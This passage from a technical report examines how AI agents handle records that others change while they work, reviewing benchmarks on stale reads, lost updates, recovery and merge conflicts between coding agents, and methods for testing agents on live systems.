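|---|---|
| Relevant writes by others | One an hour per account |
| Window length | About 40 seconds in nearly every run |
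| Hit rate | 1.1% (11 of 1,000 timed runs) |
| Failure given a hit | 60% (60 of 100 barrier runs) |
| Failure without a hit | 10% (10 of 100 runs without a change) |

The report should also describe how the grader decides, as well as what the other writers changed and when in the window they did so. If window lengths vary a lot, it should give their distribution, because a few very long windows can raise the average without adding many hits.

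With hit rate $p$, failure rate $q$ after a hit and failure rate $F_0$ without one, the overall failure rate is

$$F = (1-p)F_0 + pq$$

For this shop it is about 10.6%. At a company where someone changes each account every ten minutes and the agent's window lasts ten minutes, the hit rate is 63%. If the changes are of the same kind and the agent handles them equally badly, it will fail about 42% of the time.

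## Do agents notice a change and recover?

In the shop's invented report, the agent failed 60% of the runs in which the clerk's write fell within its window. In real experiments, the failure rate varies widely. One recent model, running in three coding tools, kept the other writer's edit in all 99 valid runs. Claude Opus 5 failed all 16 clinic bookings in which Kadu and colleagues moved the session and showed nothing extra on the final screen. The first result suggests that capable models avoid such failures by rereading before they write, while the second suggests that only the software can reliably prevent them.

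### Four stages of recovery

Suppose the clerk adds 50 after the agent has read a balance of 100. To finish the refund correctly with a tool that sets a new balance, the agent has to get through four stages:

1. Noticing: it learns that the balance is now 150.
2. Deciding whether the change matters: it realizes that 120 is no longer the right balance. A new note on the account wouldn't have affected it.
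3. Repairing: it writes 170. If it has already written 120, it has to put back the clerk's 50 as well.
4. Cleaning up: it releases any lock it holds on the account, tells the customer the correct balance and closes the complaint.

Let $n$ be the probability that the agent notices, and let $d$, $s$ and $c$ be the probabilities that it gets through each later stage after completing the ones before. Without help from the write path, the share of invalidating changes from which it recovers is

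$$r = n\,d\,s\,c$$

An agent that gets through each stage 90% of the time recovers from only 66% of such changes. A test that reports only $r$ doesn't show at which stage the agent failed in the other 34%, and the remedy depends on the stage. For example, notifying the agent of a change helps if it doesn't look again, but does little if it forgets to release its locks.

### Three coding tools and one model

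Li, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when someone edits a file between an agent's read and its write in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They first replaced the model with a script that issued each program's own commands, to see what the software allows regardless of what the model does. In all three programs, a write through the command line overwrote the other edit. The built-in writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also overwrote it, but Claude Code's rejected the write because the file had changed since the read.

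A real model, gpt-6.1-sol, then did the work. In 81 runs the other writer changed a text or binary file, and in 30 more it changed a note that the agent keeps for later sessions. Twelve of the file runs were inconclusive because the agent's write never completed. The other writer's edit survived in all 99 remaining runs, because the model either reread the file or appended its own text to the end.

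This is the best evidence that a model can make up for a missing commit guard, since the scripted runs had shown that most of these write paths would have lost the edit. If the 99 runs were independent, the true rate of lost edits would be at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. But Li, Huang and colleagues ran each combination of conditions five times, so the runs are weaker evidence than runs on 99 different tasks would be. They used only one model, and some of the Claude Code runs may have succeeded because the tool rejected a first attempt and prompted the model to look again.

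As in the shop, rereading can't protect an edit made after the second read. Appending is safer because it leaves the rest of the file unchanged, but an agent can't correct a balance or a date by adding a line at the end.

### Answering from an outdated file

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, found much less rereading. In their opening example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no.

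Their benchmark, ConcordBench-Pioneer, has 40 tasks made from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. A run goes as follows:

1. The software puts the documents in a folder and alters one or more of the facts that the answer depends on, such as a date or a name.
2. The agent searches and reads the files. It has no command line and can't change anything.
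3. As soon as the agent has read an altered sentence, a controller restores the original.
4. The agent answers, and the grader compares its answer with the one that follows from the restored files.

If the agent has only seen a file in search results, or tries to answer early, the controller restores the remaining facts at that point. Liu and colleagues varied what the agent learned about the restoration. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly:

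| What the agent receives | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The old and new text, which it must view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected text in its context | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No change during the run | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when nothing changed, so the questions weren't too hard. When something changed without notice, the models were wrong about half the time. Even that result may overstate their ability, because the questions come from HotpotQA, which has been public since 2018, and the models may have already known some of the answers.

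The alert helped only when the agent acted on it. Liu and colleagues found that GLM reread a file after the alert in 18 of 40 tasks and answered 17 of those correctly. In the other 22, it answered six correctly, a slightly lower rate than with no alert. In 14 of those 22, the alert came only when the agent was about to answer. This matches the clinic results, where a reminder without the new location did little.

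The row with corrected text comes from Concord, the software that Liu and colleagues built. It records which file each piece of the agent's context came from. When the file changes, Concord replaces the old text if the edit is small, and otherwise removes it and requires the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than showing the old and new text, because the agents didn't have to call a special tool to compare versions.

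The perfect scores should be interpreted cautiously because the prototype detects a change only if it is made through the harness's own patching command, which a clerk in another office wouldn't use. The prototype also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn from the old text. If the agent in the refund example has calculated a new balance of 120, changing the 100 in its context to 150 won't remove the 120 from its plan.

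### Seeing a change without using it

An agent can see the new information and still answer incorrectly. In ConcordBench, the agents that had to view the old and new text before answering gave 15 wrong answers in 120 runs.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a larger gap between how often agents see useful information and how often they use it. They placed complete solutions in two existing benchmarks, where agents could come across them. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In over 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and seldom revise their strategy when they find something else. Another possible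 reason is that a well-trained agent regards using a ready-made solution as cheating. That concern doesn't apply to a changed balance, so agents would probably ignore one less often than these rates suggest.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents in environments whose rules change, and asks them to describe how the environment works before and after the change. Agents gave the same description both times in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and the rate for GPT-6 Luna was 65.6%. *AdaExploreBench* attributes this to agents settling early on a partly correct description and then missing changes in whatever they left out. But working out a new rule is harder than reading a new number, so this rate doesn't apply to the shop's account either.

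Error messages don't always help. Hui and colleagues describe an agent that had to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It assumed that a schedule already existed and requested it by a guessed name. When the request failed, the agent tried more than 20 other names instead of considering that there might be no schedule. They list this as acting on stale state, but the agent's belief seems to have been wrong from the start, so the case is better evidence that agents hold on to assumptions than that they miss other people's changes.

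### Deciding and repairing

Models judge a change well when asked about it directly. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) studies how much of its finished work an agent should keep when the user changes the goal. In 150 cases adapted from STT-Arena, a new requirement conflicted with something the agent had already achieved. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged each finished part separately, and the work it kept led to a correct result in all but one case. Keeping all the finished work failed in every case. The agents in CoAgent misjudged a notice in only five of 100 trials. Both set-ups prompt the model to judge the change at the right moment, which an ordinary harness doesn't do.

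Up-to-date information doesn't always improve the work. In an experiment reported in *S-Bus*, four agents shared one record while they worked on software problems. In 499 runs, one agent stopped reading the record after its fifth step and worked from memory. The agents corrupted the record in 29.1% of those runs, compared with 40.6% of runs in which every agent kept reading. This is probably because the up-to-date agents all saw the same state and proposed the same fix, while the outdated one worked on something else. Having four agents rewrite a single record is extreme, and *S-Bus* advises against it, but the result is another reason not to count every outdated read as a failure.

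Repairing a half-finished job is harder than judging it. *Commitment Hierarchies* compared three ways for GPT-5 to continue after the goal changed, over 120 runs:

| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it starts again) | 11% |
| The changed environment and its full message history | 11% |
| The changed environment and a short list of what is done and what remains | 52% |

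The work already done helped the agent only when the harness removed the old conversation. A plausible explanation is that the history contains many steps towards the old goal, and the model keeps following them. If the same is true of changed records, a harness should announce the clerk's credit and also restate the task from the current balance. Nobody has tested this directly. In this study the user's goal changed, not a record.

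### Conflicts announced in advance

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests repairing and cleaning up on a larger scale, with 600 tasks, called rounds, in which other agents' reports contradict the evidence on a computer. In one round, an expense system shows a total of 850.00 euros from an old cache, while a photograph of the receipt, taken four minutes later, shows 725.46. The old total appears 14 times in the text that the agent can read, but the correct total appears only in the photograph.

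CLASHarness tests what an agent does once it knows of a contradiction. Its instructions tell the agent that the claims conflict, but not which one is right, so the agent doesn't have to notice the conflict on its own. Nobody changes the system while the agent works. The generating software wrote the conflict into files, messages and images beforehand, and the other agents exist only as records of what they said and did.

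To pass a round, an agent must meet every required condition. One round, about an access request, has eight conditions. Among other things, the agent must open the right image, refuse a premature request from a manager, pass a code to a security reviewer and write a report with the correct finding. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the 15 models in the main comparison, at 28.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 25.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Astra was also allowed 40 steps per round, while the others had 20. In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of rounds with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40.

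The pass rates understate how much the agents got right, because one missed condition fails the whole round. Astra met 66.7% of the conditions. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only 13.8% of rounds.

#### Finding the evidence and closing the job

The strongest models usually found the evidence. Astra opened the required image 99.7% of the time and Opus 92.5%. Weaker models more often accepted what another agent had told them.

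Agents had far more trouble with closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing a task to another agent. Even Astra and Opus failed more than 58% of them. Astra reached its step limit in only 1% of rounds, so it usually had steps left when it stopped without finishing. Code graded these actions, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. More reasoning didn't help much on the benchmark as a whole. Opus passed 23.5% of rounds at its lowest reasoning setting and 25.2% at its highest.

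A grader that checks only the shop's balance would miss such a failure, because an agent can pay the right refund and still leave the account locked.

#### Is fixing a conflict harder than finding it?

Lai and colleagues also compared rounds that require the agent to fix the conflict with rounds that require it only to investigate. In 12 of the 20 scenarios, their generator called for a step that changes the system in six of every ten rounds. In the other eight scenarios the same rule had no effect, so those show whether the six rounds were harder anyway. These are the average pass rates of all 15 models:

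| Scenarios | Rounds marked for fixing | Other rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule had an effect | 11.0% | 28.1% | −17.1 points |
| Rule had no effect | 20.4% | 19.3% | +1.1 points |

The need to fix something therefore lowered the pass rate by about 18 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 29 points, but an exact test gives p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Lai and colleagues also measured the average share of conditions met, which fell by 7.9 points, a drop that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.25). The generator followed the rule loosely, so only 41.7% of the rounds marked for fixing contained an intended change, and 25.7% of the other rounds did too. This probably makes the measured difference too small.

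Lai and colleagues conclude that agents easily spot inconsistencies but struggle to fix them. The struggle to fix them is plausible, but the claim that agents spot them easily is hard to reconcile with the data. Agents failed 72% of the rounds that asked only for investigation, even though the instructions pointed out the inconsistency. Any extra step also gives an agent another chance to make a mistake, and CLASHarness has no rounds without a conflict, so part of the drop may be unrelated to conflicts.

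### Why the results differ

The three main tests put agents in quite different situations:

| | Li, Huang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change while the agent works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice to the agent | None | None, or one of several kinds | The instructions mention the conflict |
| The agent's job | Edit a file | Answer a question | Investigate, and often fix something |
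| Stages tested | Noticing, deciding and repairing | Noticing and deciding | Deciding, repairing and cleaning up |

The pass rates in CLASHarness are consistent with the 99 successful runs, because those runs ended once the edit was safe and did not require a handover or a released lock. It is unclear why agents protected the edited files so reliably but reused outdated sentences in about half of the ConcordBench runs.

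One explanation is the type of task. Someone about to edit a file has an obvious reason to reopen it, but someone answering a question from a reference document doesn't expect the text to change between reading and answering. This fits the difference between Opus's results on the clinic and insurance jobs.

The tools could also matter. The coding agents had a command line and could append, which protects the other edit even if the agent never notices it. But ConcordBench agents could have used their file-reading tool twice, so a missing tool can't be the whole explanation. Whether an agent trusts the source may matter more. When Li, Huang and colleagues put a false date in a note, gpt-6.1-sol checked the computer's clock and ignored the note in all 30 runs, but when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. The outdated sentences in ConcordBench also came from a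 tool.

Longer runs give agents more chances to come across a change. ConcordBench agents that weren't notified took only four to six steps on average, so they had few chances to see the restored text. But *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down on long tasks, argues that one change missed early can lead to a chain of invalid actions, and that recovery becomes harder the further the plan drifts. Its category for missed changes includes agents that misjudge the effect of their own clicks, so it doesn't measure how well agents handle changes by other writers.

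Finally, Li, Huang and colleagues used a different model, gpt-6.1-sol, which may reread more than the three that ConcordBench tested.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change one thing at a time and use the same models throughout. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, gives the useful rule that each variant should break one assumption that earlier successful runs relied on and leave the grader's requirements unchanged.

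The free-shipping threshold would do as the changing fact. The agent reads 100, and another writer immediately lowers it to 50 without any notice. The tester then varies three things:

- The task is either to raise the threshold by 10 in the file or to say what it would be if the shop raised it by 10. The right number is 60 both times.
- The agent has either a tool for reading files and one for replacing them, or both of these and a command line.
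- The agent either finishes the task at once or first does about 20 steps of unrelated work.

This makes eight combinations. The agent can't succeed in any of them by appending, because the number is already in the file. The harness would have to turn off checks like Claude Code's, or log every rejected write, so that the model doesn't get credit for what the software did.

If the type of task explains the earlier results, agents will reread before editing but not before answering, whichever tools they have. If the tools explain them, the command line will help with both tasks. If the window matters, the 20 extra steps will change the success rate, and we can tell from the log of reads whether they gave the agent more chances to find the new number or made it less likely to look. If one model does equally well in all eight combinations while another does badly, the difference lies in the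 models.

With 40 different files per combination, each model needs 320 runs, and each comparison is between two groups of 160 runs. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points four times out of five, if success rates are near 50% and the runs are independent. The tester would also need control runs with no change.

Two further conditions would separate the stages. In the first, the harness shows the agent the new threshold just before it finishes, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failure to notice. In the second, the other writer changes only a comment in the file, so an agent that gives up has misjudged a harmless change. The tester can also test cleanup by requiring the agent to lock the file before editing it and then checking whether the lock is gone afterwards.

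## Several agents in one code repository

Shared code allows a comparison that the tests of noticing and recovery lack. Researchers can give the same two programming jobs to one agent, to two agents working in turn, or to two agents working at the same time, and then run the same tests on each finished program. If two agents succeed in turn but fail when working at the same time, the jobs themselves weren't too hard.

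### Separate copies and merging

Programmers usually work on separate branches instead of editing one shared folder at the same time. A branch is a copy that starts from a saved version of the program. When a programmer finishes a branch, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to the main version. Many coding agents work this way too.

While an agent works in its own copy of the repository, nobody else can change a file between the agent's read and its write, so a stale-write check like Claude Code's has nothing to detect. This only postpones conflicts, because changes others make can still conflict with the agent's until someone merges its branch, which may take days.

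Git, the most widely used version-control program, merges two branches by comparing each with the last version they shared. It reports a conflict if both branches changed the same lines, or if one deleted a file that the other edited. Merging therefore works as a commit guard against lost updates, and Git keeps both versions when it finds a conflict.

However, Git compares only text, so it can miss other kinds of conflict. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish textual conflicts from build conflicts, where the merged code doesn't compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but behaves wrongly. *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, adds that an agent may have used much of its budget before an incompatibility is found.

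### A clean merge that breaks the program

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a program that looks up prices in a database:

1. Agent A adds a cache, which keeps prices that the program has already looked up. It also changes the existing update function so that a new price clears the old one from the cache.
2. Agent B, starting from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once.
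3. Git merges the two branches without a conflict.
4. The program looks up a price of 100 and caches it. The new function lowers the price to 80 in the database, but the next lookup still returns 100.

If either agent had started from the other's finished code, it could have made the new function clear the cache. As in write skew, each change is correct by itself and neither overwrites the other.

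To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code. If $F_A$, $F_B$ and $F_{AB}$ are the sets of tests that fail each time, the number of failures due to the combination is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

The researchers gave agents the tasks from 417 pairs of real pull requests to Django. The first version of their procedure ran each change only on its own tests, but ran the merged code on both sets. If one change by itself broke the other's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Almost all the apparent conflicts disappeared once the researchers corrected this and discarded the agents' own edits to test files. Only one of 834 runs had a failure that the combination caused.

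Xia and colleagues then built harder cases from 12 real Django functions. A script renamed a function, added a required argument or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short description of the finished change, the combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs.

The two failure rates differ so much because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Developers had already reviewed and merged the real pull requests, so they had probably made the tasks compatible. The constructed tasks forced the agent to use something that the script was changing. Neither rate shows how often unreviewed agent work conflicts.

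### One agent, two in turn, or two at once

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares all three arrangements. It uses 155 pairs, each combining a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems, with a new request that another developer might plausibly make.

One pair concerns a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name in Ansible, a program for managing servers. One developer wants the function to follow the same rules in Python 2 and Python 3. Another wants an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel, one rewrote the function without the option and the other added the option to the old function. Each version passed its own tests, but Git couldn't merge them. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished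 code, the result passed both sets of tests.

Mediratta and colleagues call such pairs contradictory, although only the separate solutions conflict, and one function can meet both requirements. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to work together, as when one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes the code that uses it.

For parallel runs, the researchers try three ways of combining the changes: applying both edits, merging with Git, and having a small model resolve any conflicts. The run passes if any of the three results passes the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs:

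| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents, two alternating turns each | 50% | 80% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two parallel agents, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two parallel agents with a shared message file | 20% | 63% |
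| The same, with instructions to agree on each change | 22% | 71% |
| Two parallel agents with messages and each other's requirement | 56% | 83% |

The most useful comparison for this report's question is between one hand-off and parallel work without awareness. Both use two agents, each given only its own requirement, and about the same number of tokens, but after a hand-off the second agent can see what the first one did. This raised success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54% (p < 0.001). The 20-point gain on complementary pairs is less certain (p = 0.065).

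The pattern extends beyond Opus. Mediratta and colleagues also tested three open models in both Claude Code and Codex, on all 155 pairs. On contradictory pairs, these six combinations averaged 60% both with one agent and with a hand-off, but 19% with agents in parallel.

### Correct halves that don't fit

Judging by the published pass rates, both parallel Opus agents' changes passed their own tests in 62% of the contradictory pairs. The single agent's success rate was also 62%, so the parallel agents' lower success rate came almost entirely from combining their changes.

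In a further experiment, agents worked with access to the reference tests, which the other agents never saw. A single Opus agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of the contradictory pairs. Two parallel agents, each with its own set, succeeded on 38%, even though each passed its own tests 98% of the time. A company that tests each branch separately could therefore find nothing wrong with either branch and still be unable to use both together.

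In most cases, a company would at least find out about the failure. In 58% of the failed parallel runs on contradictory pairs, each change worked alone, and Git reported a conflict in 98% of these runs. The experiment counts such a run as a failure and stops, but in ordinary development somebody would resolve the conflict, perhaps an agent that can see both versions, as in Geng and Neubig's system. The 16% therefore measures how often the two changes fit together without further work by the agents, not how often a company would end up with a broken program.

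Complementary pairs fail less often, but their failures are harder to notice. In 53% of the failures, the changes merged successfully but used different names, arguments or data formats. Only a test of the combined code would catch these mismatches.

#### Overwriting without a race

Agents that work in turn can still destroy each other's work. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the agent taking over removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. The first agent's requirement survived in 37% of the sequential runs where this happened, compared with 73% of the others.

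Showing agents who had made which edits doubled the rate of such overwrites, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs across all pairs. Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to make agents more careful. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own requirement and took them for failed attempts to meet it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. A frozen test could reproduce this failure by giving an agent a repository containing somebody else's recent work.

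### Why messages helped so little

Neither telling Opus that another agent existed nor providing the shared message file improved its results significantly. A version with separate inboxes and instructions to agree on each change reached 32% on contradictory pairs, significantly better than the 16% Opus reached when it wasn't told about the other agent (p = 0.04). However, this version used 2.23 times as many tokens as a single agent.

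In 88% of their conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents brought up the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of all messages unread, and they read less than a quarter before making their first edit. Some runs failed even after a good agreement because the agents formatted the same lines differently, or because each left the merging to the other.

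Success rose to 56% when each agent received the other's requirement as well as a way to send messages, but the agents used 2.74 times as many tokens as the single agent. In 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents decided who would write the disputed code. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took on both requirements and the other withdrew, which is much the same as using a single agent.

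Messaging had a similar limit in an earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave pairs of agents 652 tasks. Each task was to add two features to the same open-source library. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but didn't significantly raise the success rate for any of them. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

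### Pairs that conflict and pairs that don't

In CooperBench, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, completed 25% of the tasks when working in pairs. A single agent assigned both features completed about twice as many. The single agent differs from each paired agent in two ways, because it knows both requirements and sees all the code as it is written. Khatua and colleagues didn't test two agents working in turn, which would have separated these effects.

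Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, a later test of the design mentioned above, added one. He chose 15 CooperBench pairs marked as conflicting and 15 marked as clean, and ran each three times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A run passed if both features worked in the combined program:

| Arrangement | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Always one after the other | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
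| Claim Plane, strict version | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Claim Plane, flexible version | 15 of 45 | 5 of 45 |

The clean pairs serve as a control. On these pairs, parallel runs passed as often as serial runs, which suggests that the harm comes from changes that affect each other, not from splitting the work between parallel agents. Working in turn on clean pairs would have taken longer without raising the pass rate. Over the whole study, Nikolaev estimates an average time of 181 seconds in series and 134 in parallel.

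The study is small, though. Its 30 pairs come from only seven tasks in three Python projects, so the three runs of each pair add little independent evidence. The software also called the models one by one and started each agent from the original code, so the parallel agents didn't run at the same time. This is enough to study changes that agents make without seeing each other's work, but not the timing of individual reads and writes.

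#### Sorting the pairs in advance

Claim Plane tries to make agents take turns only where needed. Before any coding starts, a planning model lists the parts of the program that each agent will probably change. If the lists overlap, the software makes the agents work one at a time.

The strict version was as reliable as always making agents take turns because it made them do so in 87 of 90 runs, including 42 of the 45 with clean pairs. Like ShiftGuard's global-epoch guard, it prevented harm by blocking nearly everything. The flexible version reserved less code at the start and let agents claim more from their lists later. It made agents take turns in only 6 of the 45 clean runs, but it stopped any agent that tried to edit code outside its list, which ended 46 of the 90 runs. In 45 of those, the plan had named the file but not the part the agent tried to edit. Because the plans predicted files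 much better than lines, Nikolaev concludes that the software needs a way to approve additions to an agent's list while it works.

### Pull requests in real projects

None of these experiments shows how often agents' changes overlap in practice. Xu and colleagues studied this in a curated set of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents made to 2,807 GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They found 79.4% of these pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project.

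That figure overstates how much the agents' work overlaps, because a pull request can stay open for days after the agent has finished, and the other changes may have nothing to do with it. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex. Ten busy projects account for 91.4% of the pairs, and 60% of the projects had no overlap at all.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that only 7.38% of overlapping pairs changed a file in common. A third of those shared only files such as documentation or settings. A pull request can still have a considerable risk of sharing a file with another if many are open. If ten others are open and each has a 7.38% chance of sharing a file with it, the chance that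 at least one does is $1 - 0.9262^{10}$, or about 54%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they probably aren't within one project.

#### Replaying the merges

Xu and colleagues tested how often the changes clashed by taking one overlapping pair of each available kind from each sampled project and having Git try to merge the two branches. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). The confidence intervals don't overlap, and Xu and colleagues describe the difference as clear.

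Projects that use several agent products may differ from other projects in ways that make conflicts more likely, so Subramanian and colleagues also compared mixed and same-product pairs within the same project. The difference was then much less clear. Among the 60 projects with a usable pair of each kind, the mixed pair conflicted in 26 and the same-product pair in 17. Only the mixed pair conflicted in 15 projects, and only the same-product pair in 6, a split that chance could produce fairly easily (p = 0.078). The products also differ in how often their own pull requests conflict, and this alone would lead to an expected conflict rate of 37.4% for the mixed pairs. The researchers therefore no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

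They also found that 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs had no changed file in common. This can happen when the two branches start from different versions of a project. The newer branch contains whatever other people added to the main version in the meantime, and those additions may clash with the older branch. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 merged cleanly. So at least 29% of the 167 conflicts involved changes that neither pull request had made. These were conflicts with other concurrent writers, not between the two agents in the pair. *AgenticFlict* (2026) measured conflicts with the main version more directly and, according to Xu and colleagues, found them in 27.67% of agent pull requests.

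The replays leave out build and semantic conflicts, because nobody ran the merged programs. They also date from when agents were less capable and less widely used, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

### Concurrency or missing information

Opus's score on contradictory pairs fell from 62% with one agent to 16% with two parallel agents unaware of each other. Dividing the work between two agents working one after the other lowered the score by 8 points, or four pairs out of 50, which is too few to be sure of an effect. Having the agents work in parallel instead lowered it by another 38 points.

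The second loss is so large partly because Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if the reference solutions failed when merged. In the earlier model of the gap, this puts $h$, the share of hits that are invalidating, close to one, compared with close to zero in Nikolaev's clean pairs.

Parallel Opus agents that knew each other's requirement did about as well as agents working in turn, so working at the same time isn't harmful in itself. The harm comes from making a change without knowing about another change that affects it. This is likely when agents work in parallel, and letting them send messages prevents it only if they read the messages in time and act on them. But the six combinations with open models averaged 48% when agents knew each other's requirement and 60% with a hand-off, so for them knowing the requirement didn't fully replace seeing the code.

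### Why code may be a favourable case

Code has several protections that most shared records lack. Version control keeps every committed version, so a developer can recover both changes when two conflict. The shop's account stores only the latest balance, so nobody can restore an earlier one.

A branch also delays the consequences of a faulty change, which nobody outside the project will notice until someone merges and releases it. A refund or an email takes effect at once. A project can also run its tests on the merged code before anyone uses it, while few companies have comparable tests for a customer's account. Trying a merge is quick. In Subramanian and colleagues' records, half of the attempts took 0.02 seconds or less, and they advise projects that can try merges to check every pair of changes instead of predicting which ones will conflict.

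A branch stays open much longer than a refund takes to process, so other people and programs have more time to change the code an agent is relying on. A change to one function can also affect code all over a program. Agents may therefore encounter changes that invalidate their work more often in code than in customer records, but the damage in code is usually easier to find and undo.

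## Testing with real users and on live systems

Real clerks, unlike scripted or replayed ones, react to what the agent does, which changes what the agent finds when it next reads the account. The safest way to include real people's writes in a test is to replay old writes on a copy of the database, and the riskiest is to run a randomised comparison among paying customers.

### Replaying recorded writes on a copy

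The tester copies the database, lets the agent work on the copy and replays the changes that staff made to the original. Because the copy runs the company's own software, the tester can measure how often real writes fall between the agent's read and its write, and how often a commit guard rejects the agent's writes. The replay can't show how staff would have reacted to the agent.

A careless replay can also cause failures that aren't the agent's fault. Suppose the agent issues a refund of 20, raising a balance from 100 to 120, and the next log entry records a clerk adding 50 by setting the balance to 150. The replay writes 150 and erases the refund, but a real clerk would have read 120 and written 170. The tester should instead replay the clerk's request to add 50 and let the software calculate the balance.

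Some failures occur only under conditions that a copy of the system lacks. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a messaging system with deadlocks that an agent couldn't reproduce on a local machine, although it could reproduce the data volume. The deadlocks occurred only in production, where many processes ran at once and transactions stayed open, holding locks, during calls to outside services. A log of completed writes doesn't show how long each lock lasted.

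### Logging proposals without applying them

The agent can also work on the live system with read-only access. When it tries to write, the harness records the proposed write and reports success, while a clerk does the actual job. The tester can then count how many proposed writes would have overwritten someone's change. This method measures window lengths and hit rates under real traffic without risking anyone's balance.

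However, a logged proposal never affects what others do next. No clerk sees the agent's refund and corrects it, and no customer writes back to complain. The refund doesn't show up in the account either, so if the agent reads the balance again and still finds 100, it may reasonably conclude that the write failed and try again. The harness can add the agent's proposals to whatever it reads later, but then the agent works with different balances from everyone else. The method is therefore best for tasks that end with a single write.

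The clerk's work can also inflate the hit rate. If the clerk pays the same refund while the agent is still reading the policy, the account undergoes a change that wouldn't happen if the agent were working alone. The tester should count the clerk's writes of this kind separately.

### A limited release with undo

In a limited release, the agent's writes take effect, but only for a small share of the work, such as 5% of refunds, with none above 20. The company can now see whether clerks notice the agent's mistakes, whether customers complain, and whether the agent finishes the job after a guard refuses a write.

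A small release produces few collisions. With the earlier invented figures of a 1.1% hit rate and a 60% failure rate after a hit, only about seven of 1,000 refund runs would be hit and then fail. The company also learns very little from a small release about collisions between agents. If the agent handles 5% of tasks, chosen at random, it handles both tasks in only 0.25% of overlapping pairs, compared with every pair after a full release.

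Undoing a write can cause a lost update. Suppose the agent wrongly adds 20 to a balance of 100, and a clerk then adds 50, which makes 170. If the company restores the saved balance of 100, it erases the clerk's credit. It should subtract 20 instead, leaving 150. Even that may fail if the customer has already spent the money, and nobody can take back an email that the customer has read.

### Why randomising individual tasks can mislead

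To find out whether the agent does better than clerks, a company could randomly assign each refund request to the agent or a clerk. This works if the outcome of one request doesn't depend on who handles the others. Statisticians call such dependence interference, and shared records can easily cause it. For example, if the agent overwrites a credit that a clerk entered, the error appears in the clerk's results.

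Suppose that clerks get 5% of refunds wrong through their own mistakes and the agent gets 7% wrong. In addition, the agent's overwrites spoil other refunds, whoever made them. If the agent handled every request, they would spoil a further 8% of refunds, and if it handled half, 4%. Adding these percentages gives the following failure rates:

| Share of requests the agent handles | Clerks' failures | Agent's failures |
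|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | |
| Half | 9% | 11% |
| All | | 15% |

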